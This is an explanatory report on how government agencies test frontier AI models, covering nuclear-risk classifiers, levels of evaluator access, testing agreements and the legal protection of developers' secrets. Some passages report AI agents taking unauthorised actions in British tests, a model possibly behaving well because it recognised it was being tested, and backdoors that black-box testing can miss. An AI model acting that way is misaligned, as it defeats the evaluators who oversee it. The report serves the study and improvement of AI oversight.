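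Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. A company spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* that the test set had more than 300 prompts. These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a suspicious conversation, not how much Claude knows about building a bomb, which was the original subject of the tests.

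### What 300 prompts can show

The make-up of the test set follows from the published percentages. The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its mistakes were harmful prompts that it labelled benign. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and was wrong about 3.8% of all prompts. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. A set of 315 prompts would fit all the figures, with 12 of 230 harmful prompts missed and none of the 85 benign ones wrongly flagged.

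Eighty-five benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still have about a 43% chance of flagging none of the 85, and one that wrongly flags 3.5% would have about a 5% chance.

That uncertainty matters because, in real use, almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations on such subjects and ten harmful ones, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 1,000 of the harmless conversations and nine or ten of the harmful ones, so about 99% of its warnings would be wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that labelled every conversation harmless would be 99.99% accurate without detecting any of the harmful ones.

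The estimate for harmful prompts is more precise because there were more of them. The classifier missed 12 of 230, so the true miss rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 3% and 9%. But the prompts were artificial, and Anthropic described them as clear examples. Someone trying to avoid detection would ask less obvious questions, perhaps spread over several conversations. The company also improved the classifier over repeated rounds of testing and didn't report whether the final figures came from new prompts. If they came from prompts already used to improve the classifier, they would overstate its accuracy.

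The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. These conversations were only about current events, during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence that it works outside the original test, although the prompts were deliberately alarming.

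The test was good enough to justify trying the classifier on real traffic with a second check to back it up, which is how Anthropic used it. It was far too small to support automatic action against users. Another developer would need to repeat the test, because people may phrase their questions differently when using a different product.

### How much a chatbot could help a bomb programme

Some experts doubt that nuclear knowledge is the right thing to worry about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops on the subject in 2025 with a disarmament centre in Vienna. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting weapons-grade material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. It suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be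 more useful than concentrating on what models can do. This conclusion suits the companies that fund the forum, but it rests on the physical fact that information alone cannot enrich uranium.

The forum considered thieves and saboteurs, but its argument applies even more strongly to a government that wants a bomb. Such a government can hire physicists, but it has to spend years building enrichment plants or reactors, however capable its computers are. Capable people have also long been able to work out the basic design. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. A chatbot that sped up the design work wouldn't help much if producing the plutonium took ten years.

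The counter-argument is that a weapons programme needs many kinds of expertise besides bomb design. Its engineers have to make centrifuges work, machine difficult metals and hide all this from inspectors, and people who can do these things are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff a country needs to design and conceal a bomb. A programme with fewer specialists would have fewer people for foreign intelligence services to notice. The article simulates a race between technologies that help build weapons and technologies that help detect them. The results depend on assumptions about how fast each kind of technology improves, so they show what could happen and don't measure any existing model.

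The sceptics make the stronger case about a country starting from nothing. They are less convincing about a country that already has the material and wants smaller or more reliable warheads, because design knowledge is a larger part of what it lacks. The same is true of a group that has stolen material. The international rules that the forum cites require the strictest protection for 2 kilograms of plutonium or more, and 2 kilograms is light enough to carry.

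NNSA also needs to test whether a model can reconstruct American weapon secrets from public text, even if no foreign programme would gain much from those secrets. For this reason, the 2024 memorandum called for recommendations on preventing the disclosure of Restricted Data.

The workshops also confirmed that companies find this subject hard to test alone. Participants said progress was difficult without nuclear expertise and highly classified information, so the forum kept to the security of civilian sites and materials. Its future plans include tests that need no classified information, but NNSA would still have to do any testing on weapon design.

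### The Restricted Data cloud of 2026

On 30 June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, meaning approval for use across the organisation. Other clouds may have received narrower approvals earlier, perhaps including one for the Claude pilot.

The cloud connects NNSA's laboratories with the factories and other sites that make and maintain the weapons, so staff in different states can work on the same data with the same tools. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said the agency had to rely on commercial clouds because the AI industry now invests far more than the government. "We can no longer have a five- to seven-year procurement cycle," he said, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026).

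Testing AI in such a cloud could avoid the awkwardness of the 2024 pilot. NNSA could load a model into a system approved for the secret questions and reference answers. Physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore could question the same copy, and the transcripts could stay in that system while a classifier reviewed them. However, the approval only goes up to Secret, so questions involving Top Secret Restricted Data would still need another system.

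NNSA hasn't announced any evaluation work for the cloud. The uses it lists are product development and engineering, simulation, data analysis and the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In an earlier request for ideas from industry, with replies due in January 2026, NNSA asked how it could develop and run AI models for physics and engineering on classified systems.

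Evaluators may still benefit if weapons designers want a frontier model on the cloud. NNSA would then have to buy suitable chips, approve the software and agree on terms with a developer, and evaluators could use the same installation. They would also need reserved computing time, an automated connection to the model and the right to bring in unreleased versions, and designers are unlikely to ask for any of these.

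### Other developers' models

The 2024 memorandum covered models from any source, and Anthropic offered its approach to other companies so that they could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Much less is public about NNSA's work with those companies' models. OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer are meant to speed up national security research, according to NNSA (2025). Staff at Los Alamos could ask them the kinds of questions NNSA asked Claude, and may have done so.

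Several developers have testing arrangements with NIST's centre, which could involve NNSA through the TRAINS Taskforce. The details they gave in May 2026 weren't about nuclear risk. OpenAI, for example, said it was working with the centre on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defending computer systems, according to teiss. NNSA could still have tested other developers' models through this route without announcing it, since it kept its work with Anthropic quiet for seven months.

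That work came into doubt in late February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). An agency that stops buying a company's products may still have good reason to test them, because the public will go on using them. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it lets them make exceptions of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements".

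## How government evaluators get access to models

The National Nuclear Security Administration could question Claude about nuclear weapons because Anthropic agreed to supply the model. Government evaluators depend on the developer for access to every closed model, and the developer decides how much access they get. Some get only the access any customer can buy, while others may get a copy of the weights on a government computer.

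*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three depths. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the replies. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal numbers or train it further. White-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model. A test also depends on what the developer tells the testers about the model and how much time they get. More information doesn't always make up for shallow access. For example, a tester who knew everything about the training data but could only send prompts could still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

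### The public product

Any agency can buy a subscription or API access. With either, it can measure what an ordinary customer can get from the model and how well the safeguards hold. It can't reliably find the most the model can do, because filters block many of the answers it needs and usage limits may stop it from trying enough times. The developer takes no extra risk, but any danger the testers find is already in a product that customers can buy.

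This form of access can leave many of a model's abilities untested, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic sold Fable to everyone but let only selected American organisations use Mythos, which does biological and hacking work that Fable blocks. An evaluator with only a Fable subscription could have tested the blocks but not most of the abilities they restrict.

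### A connection to an unreleased model

A developer can instead give testers a private connection to a model it hasn't released. The testers still only send prompts and read replies, but the developer has time to fix what they find or delay the launch. The earlier testing starts, the more the model may change before release, so early results may not apply to the released version.

Developers worry that giving evaluators access to their models could lead to leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen logins and access that stays open after the test ends. Google supported the project, which covered only private evaluators. A government agency may have better security than a small company, but foreign spies have more reason to attack it.

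The agency needs little hardware of its own because the model runs on the developer's chips, but this also means the developer controls how much computing the test gets. If the developer limited testers to the output of one server from the earlier worked example, they would finish only about an eighth of the ten-billion-token test in a week.

### A version with fewer safeguards

Closed models usually have two layers of protection. System-level safeguards are separate programs that check prompts and answers and block some of them. Model-level safeguards are refusal behavior that the developer trained into the weights. A developer can switch off system-level safeguards for a single account, but to remove model-level safeguards it has to supply a different version of the model, often called "helpful-only".

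NIST says it often receives models with "reduced or removed safeguards", and "reduced" can mean that some safeguards remain. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI compared that Chinese model with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It tested the three American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards off but refusal training still in place. Any remaining refusals would have lowered the scores, so the American models may have been more capable than the results suggest.

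Giving testers a helpful-only model also increases the developer's risk. Someone who stole a tester's login could use the model for a real attack, and an AI agent without its usual restraints may do damage by itself if the test network has a path to the internet.

### The model's reasoning and further training

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The raw reasoning can show whether a model that failed a question was unable to answer it or withheld the answer, and it may also show that the model recognised it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it one level higher, so two agreements for the same "level" of access could differ on whether evaluators see it.

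Testers learn more from log-probabilities, which give the likelihood the model assigned to each token it could have written. Suppose that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply with a particular dangerous phrase. A tester who sampled 1,000 replies would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate its likelihood by multiplying the figures for successive tokens. For a phrase of three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 10%:

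0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The method works best for short, exact answers. A model can word a laboratory procedure in many different ways, and a model that reasons before answering may reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning.

These scores can also reveal trade secrets. A model computes them for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out how long that list is, and so learn something about the model's size and design.

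Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, gives a better estimate of the worst it could do. Testers train the model on examples of a dangerous task and check whether it shows an ability that prompts didn't bring out. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves. If the training happens on the developer's servers, the testers have to send their examples there, which rules out classified ones. The developer also ends up with a more dangerous version of its model to guard.

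### Weights in a government enclave

Evaluators can use classified questions if the model runs inside a government enclave, a closed computing environment with controlled entry. The developer then has to trust the government, and often a cloud company, to guard the weights.

Testers can have a copy of a model in an enclave and still lack white-box access, because a cloud company can install the weights so that testers can only send prompts. Conversely, a developer could offer tools for examining a model's internals while keeping the weights on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried full white-box access on a closed model. Their evidence that such access helps evaluators find more comes from open models.

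Where the model runs matters more than the depth of access for nuclear questions, while depth matters more for a model that might be hiding an ability. Location matters for nuclear questions because NNSA can't send them to a company.

| Form of access | Hardware government needs | Who can see the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ordinary computers | The developer or the cloud company that hosts the model |
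| Connection to an unreleased model | Ordinary computers, plus a simulated network for hacking tests | The developer |
| Fewer safeguards | The same, with stronger isolation | The developer |
| Reasoning, log-probabilities or further training | Ordinary computers if the developer does the training; otherwise AI servers | The developer, which may also see the training examples |
| Weights in an enclave | AI servers with room for the whole model, on an approved network | People the government admits |

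A contract can forbid a developer from storing or reading an agency's test questions. But the questions still have to reach the developer's servers in readable form for the model to answer them, and the agency has few ways to check that nobody kept a copy.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the institute couldn't have sued a company for withholding a model.

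The agreements continued after the administration that made them left office. By May 2026 the centre, now CAISI, had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST. That phrase fits the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Nextgov/FCW reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also had earlier voluntary agreements.

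The centre announced its new agreements with those three companies on 5 May. They cover assessments before and after release, as well as joint research, and allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement specifies neither a minimum length for a test nor which models a company must offer, and it mentions no penalty for withholding one. A June 2026 executive order has since provided for a 30-day access period, but participation is still voluntary.

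### The British institute's terms

British evaluators have sometimes had at least as much access as their American colleagues. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and security information. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave both countries' institutes several versions of their safeguards, details of known weaknesses, and the scores their classifiers assigned to prompts. A tester can use these scores to see how close a prompt came to being blocked and adjust the next one, while a customer learns only whether the prompt got through.

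The British institute's access was less reliable than its American counterpart's. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had done so with one of its models. By 25 September, Anthropic had withheld a second model and OpenAI was reportedly going to do the same, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

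The White House's request that American agencies finish their reviews first probably explains most of this. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos 5.1 to American organisations doesn't explain it alone, because it had similarly restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, and still let the British institute test it.

During that earlier test, in July, British testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. Anthropic later paused some outside hacking evaluations while it tightened its controls. A developer may therefore have a good safety reason for suspending access, but under a voluntary system it alone judges whether it does. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has defended the voluntary system but hasn't ruled out a law, according to eWeek's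 *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Few published tests include how long the evaluators had. One exception is the British institute's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in September 2025. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's report on the model, give the period as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another. They treat the test as an example of black-box access before release.

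With a week of access, evaluators can mostly run only the tests they already have, such as known jailbreaks and public benchmarks, and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They rarely have time to build a new test for an ability that surprises them, or to find out whether the model or their own software caused a failed run.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had the same short period to test Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. A longer test could have helped settle this, especially with access to the model's internals.

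Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Over four weeks, the ten-billion-token test would need only about two of the illustrative servers, and staff would have time to investigate odd results. Companies object that long tests tie up their employees and can delay a launch. They can partly make up for a short test by sharing more information. OpenAI, for example, told the evaluator METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. This took OpenAI little time, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

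### Models that anyone can download

CAISI needed no permission to test GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers with NVIDIA H200, B200 and B300 chips. It had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on similar cloud servers in April. CAISI could therefore test leading Chinese models without a national laboratory, a classified network or a large computer of its own.

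CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 instead of using Z.ai's online service, so that it could control the settings and keep its questions from the company. The copy was compressed to one byte per parameter, and was apparently the same version that Z.ai runs for its customers. To make sure that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had weakened the model, CAISI's engineers reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

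GLM-5.2 did noticeably worse against a competing model on CAISI's private questions than on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% in CAISI's tests, close to the 79% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored. On PortBench, which CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which could explain part of the difference. PortBench also tests a different skill, translating programs from one language to another, so the scores don't prove that Z.ai trained on the public test.

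CAISI (2026) found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models that were two months old, while CAISI measured a gap of eight months. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which the model did badly.

The centre still had to send its questions to American companies' models through online services. It therefore protected PortBench better from Z.ai and DeepSeek than from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it also needs to measure fairly.

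Open weights let evaluators go much further than these tests did. CAISI could have removed GLM-5.2's refusal training, as a criminal could, but it did not test any model with that training removed. Even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. CAISI described its safeguard findings as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

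A Chinese company can also delay this kind of test. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 but did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They reported that they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

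The assessment was still useful. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in web browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the one success shows only that Kimi K3 could break into a small, poorly protected business. Anyone who relied on the assessment had four days' warning before people could download the model and remove its safeguards.

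### Testing Claude during the Pentagon dispute

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic could easily have ended the government's access to Claude. In early March 2026, days after President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. No law would have prevented Anthropic from responding by withdrawing from voluntary testing.

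There is no public sign that the designation cut off CAISI's access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, about a month after the designation, and CAISI was testing it that month, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company had also briefed the Department of Commerce on the model's capabilities. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included scores for Mythos Preview with its system-level safeguards off, which Anthropic would have had to arrange. The centre therefore had special access to one of the company's most sensitive models during the dispute.

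Some officials who had supported the ban also wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In April the administration was negotiating access for civilian agencies such as the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect power grids and banks, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Defense Department's National Security Agency was testing Mythos in classified settings by late June, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). CISA, which had no access in April, was using Mythos by early July to look for flaws in government software. In August the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the administration's new voluntary hacking tests, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

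The effect on nuclear testing is less certain, because it isn't public whether NNSA went on to test newer Claude models.

Both sides had reasons to continue the testing. Anthropic wanted to show that its models were safe and useful to the government, and officials wanted to know what Mythos could do to American networks. Those reasons were especially strong in 2026 because Mythos was very good at hacking. An administration might make less effort to test an ordinary model from a company it disliked, and a company less interested in safety might stop offering its models for testing.

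The courts have reached different conclusions about the designation, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. A judge blocked the designation in March, and in August a federal court in California found that the designation under one of the laws was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court considered the designation under the other law. At its hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might impose new restrictions, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas raised the broader concern that "the model is unpredictable". Every frontier model is unpredictable, which is as much a reason to test Claude as to avoid buying it.

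On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The decision concerns the government's right to keep Claude out of its supply chain, so it gives CAISI no power to demand Anthropic's next model.

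## Legal protection for the secrets developers share

A developer that lets the government test an unreleased model also reveals things it hides from its rivals, such as how its safeguards work, where they fail and when the model will go on sale. American law already keeps most of this information from the public. It protects what evaluators discover themselves less strongly, and it doesn't generally stop regulators from using what a developer volunteers. Two bills in Congress would add protection, but one of them, read literally, would also keep evaluators in other agencies from seeing the material they need.

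### What a developer could lose

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Journalists use the act, and businesses use it to learn about their competitors. A request covers only records the agency holds, so it doesn't cover weights that stay on the developer's servers. It may cover test transcripts, emails about a launch date, and weights stored in a government enclave.

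Secrets can also leak through people. An official or contractor who works on a test may later join a rival company, and even a casual remark that a particular training method worked could save a competitor months of work. A developer may also have to leave its weights on a competitor's hardware, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run classified clouds for the government and also develop their own models.

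The developer may also worry about what the government will do with the results. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, a regulator could open an investigation. Someone later harmed by the model could use the test report in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Either outcome could make the company regret volunteering for the test.

### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

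FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the agency obtained from a person, a term that includes companies.

Courts define trade secrets narrowly here. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington limited the term to secrets used in making a product. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, the same court ruled in 2001 that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product. By that reasoning, a developer's training method is a trade secret, but its model's score on a hacking test probably isn't.

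The score would therefore have to qualify as confidential commercial information, a category the Supreme Court widened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each grocery store took in food stamps. Under the old test, the department could usually withhold information that companies had to submit only by showing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The court abandoned that test on 24 June 2019 by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, writing for the dissenters, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

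*Exemption 4*, a set of Department of Justice training slides, lays out up to three questions that agencies now work through. They first ask whether the company itself keeps the information private. A fact that a developer has published in its own safety report fails this test. If the information is private, they ask whether the government promised confidentiality, explicitly or implicitly. If it made no promise, they ask whether it indicated that it would publish the information. If the government gave no indication either way, that favours the company. A developer with a written promise from NIST is therefore in a strong position.

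Argus Leader changed less for AI testing than for many other programmes, because AI testing is voluntary and the old test already protected voluntary submissions that the company didn't customarily release. The decision would matter more if Congress made testing compulsory.

The harder requirement is that the agency must have obtained the information from a person, a term that excludes federal agencies. A summary of a developer's documents stays protected even when officials write it. But when government evaluators ask a model their own questions and calculate a score, the government has arguably created new information. The developer could argue that every answer came from a model it supplied. Courts don't appear to have settled this for AI models.

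A developer can't be sure that even its participation will stay secret. In 2015 a judge let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could affect their business. But in 2023, in a case about contractors' names, the appeals court in Washington ruled that commercial consequences alone weren't enough and that the information itself had to be commercial.

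A surprise release is unlikely, however. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to consult a company before releasing information it may consider confidential, and the company can go to court to stop the release.

### The Trade Secrets Act

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a secret, but the penalty for leaking one comes from the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. An official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The act covers processes, operations and "style of work" as well as trade secrets in the narrow sense. It also largely removes an agency's discretion to release material that Exemption 4 covers, because doing so could be a crime.

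The act applies to federal officers and employees and a few other groups, including private-sector staff on loan under one exchange scheme, but it doesn't list ordinary contractors. This is a large gap for AI testing because private contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore. A weapons physicist who reads a model's answers at one of these laboratories is usually not a federal employee. The laboratory's contract can impose a similar duty of secrecy. A separate law makes it a crime for anyone to steal trade secrets, but prosecutors may struggle to show that a careless remark was theft.

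Even a case against a federal employee isn't easy to bring. Prosecutors have to prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The developer can't bring the case itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the act gives companies no right to sue. The act also doesn't prevent disclosures that another law authorises, such as a release that FOIA requires.

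### CRADAs and Scale AI's agreement

A CRADA, the standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory, fills part of the gap in Exemption 4. Congress created CRADAs in 1986. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and buildings but not money, while the partner can contribute any of these, including money. An ordinary government purchase doesn't qualify as a CRADA.

Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code bars the laboratory from ever disclosing the partner's confidential business information. For up to five years, the agency may also protect results the two sides produce together, including from FOIA requests, if those results would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the partner. This removes the dispute over who produced the information. Because protection for results is optional, a developer should have it written into the agreement.

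Five years of protection is long enough for most results about a particular model, which its developer will probably have replaced by then. Test questions may stay useful for longer. An agency can extend the protection to 30 years, but only if the information could reasonably take that long to commercialise. Congress had technologies such as nuclear power in mind. The condition doesn't fit a finding that a model gives good advice on nerve agents, because that finding isn't being developed into a product.

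Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has a CRADA with the US institute. The two announced it in February 2025, and its first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. The sensitive material was the questions, which lose their value if developers train models on them. The law would protect a question indefinitely if Scale brought it to the project as its own confidential information, but perhaps for only five years if the two sides wrote it together. Scale says it can't give details of any other work with the institute.

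The 20 months between the announcement and the first product suit a research partnership better than a one-week test before a launch. The parent agency of a contractor-run laboratory also has up to 30 days to review each proposed agreement, although it can waive the review or supply a standard form. A developer and a laboratory would therefore need to sign a general agreement well before a new model was ready.

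### Nondisclosure agreements and classification

A nondisclosure agreement can bind people the Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover, such as a contractor's engineers or a visiting academic. It can also set rules that no statute contains, such as barring an evaluator from working on a rival's model for six months. It can't override FOIA, because an agency can't contract out of a law, but it can help indirectly, because a signed promise is good evidence of the assurance that mattered in Argus Leader. It also can't stop federal employees from reporting wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. If someone breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages, but any competitor that has learned the secret will still know it.

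Classification gives much stronger protection. FOIA exempts properly classified records, and people who leak them can face long prison sentences. But officials can classify information only to protect national security. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying it to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, so a company's launch date or training budget would rarely qualify.

Classification also takes control of the findings away from the developer, which can't show favourable ones to its customers. Officials at a regulatory agency could still see the findings if they had the right clearances and a reason to read them.

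### What the House clause would protect

The bills use FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, so officials wouldn't have to decide whether each document was commercial or had come from a company. The table sets out the two clauses, from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and S. 3952 as introduced in the U.S. Senate.

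| | H.R. 9363 substitute | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Anything a developer or evaluator gives the director for the centre's work | Whatever the company deems confidential |
| Publication | Only with the company's consent | Only in aggregated form that doesn't identify the company |
| Access within government | No limit | The centre, or NIST for the testbed programme |
| Use by regulators | Forbidden | Unmentioned |
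| End of protection | Five years after enactment | Seven years for the testbed programme; no end date for the centre's own clause |

The House clause covers "any information", so the centre could refuse to release a document that was never confidential. But the clause applies only to what the company provides, and another part of the bill lets the director publish the centre's own evaluations without asking the developer. The bill doesn't settle which rule applies to a test transcript. A developer would probably argue that publishing a transcript requires its consent because the transcript consists of information from its model, while the director would argue that the test was the government's work. This gap is odd because the developer and the public care most about the results.

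The ban on regulatory use covers federal, state, local and tribal governments. None of the existing protections contains such a general ban. A similar provision in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share data about cyberattacks, explicitly includes enforcement actions and covers only lawful activities. H.R. 9363 doesn't explicitly include enforcement actions or limit the ban to lawful activities, so a court could decide that a state attorney general's lawsuit isn't regulation, or that the ban protects a company even when it has broken the law.

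The ban doesn't cover private lawsuits. An exemption from FOIA doesn't automatically keep a document out of a civil case, and a plaintiff can demand the same document from the company. The bill also doesn't prevent the government from using test results to decide what to buy, and refusing to buy a product isn't obviously a form of regulation. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply chain risk suggests that a developer could fear such decisions at least as much as regulation.

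Timing causes two further problems. First, the clause protects companies that can develop or evaluate a "covered" AI system, but the centre would have up to 180 days after enactment to define that term. A company that shared something before the term was defined couldn't be sure the clause applied. Second, the whole section expires after five years, with no provision for secrets the centre already holds. The 2015 cybersecurity law preserves protection for information shared before it expires. Without a similar provision, developers would have to rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act to protect secrets they had already shared, and might share less as the deadline approached.

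The clause has had little public scrutiny. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 a week after it was introduced, and none of the amendments the committee listed concerned confidentiality.

### Whether the Senate clause would shut out other agencies

S. 3952 would limit access to a company's confidential material to the company itself and the centre. Read literally, this would exclude the National Nuclear Security Administration, the National Security Agency and the other members of the TRAINS Taskforce, who now help with tests.

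The conflict is greatest in the testbed programme that NIST would run with the Department of Energy, because only NIST and the developer could see the developer's confidential material. The department's scientists could apparently own the computers, load the model and write the nuclear questions, but not read the developer's notes on how its safeguards work.

How much this would obstruct other agencies' testing depends on what "content" means, which the bill doesn't define. If it means only documents, other agencies could still test the model but would lack some background. If it includes the model, they couldn't test it at all. A judge would probably avoid that result, because it would make the joint programme pointless. An agency's lawyers might be more cautious, particularly because the Trade Secrets Act carries criminal penalties.

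Developers decide what is confidential, so they could get around the limit by leaving some material unmarked or giving it to the Department of Energy under a separate agreement. But this would let a developer choose which agencies examined its model. For example, a company in a dispute with the Pentagon could keep the National Security Agency from examining its model by marking everything confidential.

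The bill does let officials pass aggregated, deidentified information to other agencies. Removing names works for a survey of thousands of businesses, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A report that an unnamed developer's model was unusually good at hacking would identify the company to anyone who followed the subject. If officials removed enough detail to prevent that, the report would do little to help someone defend a power grid.

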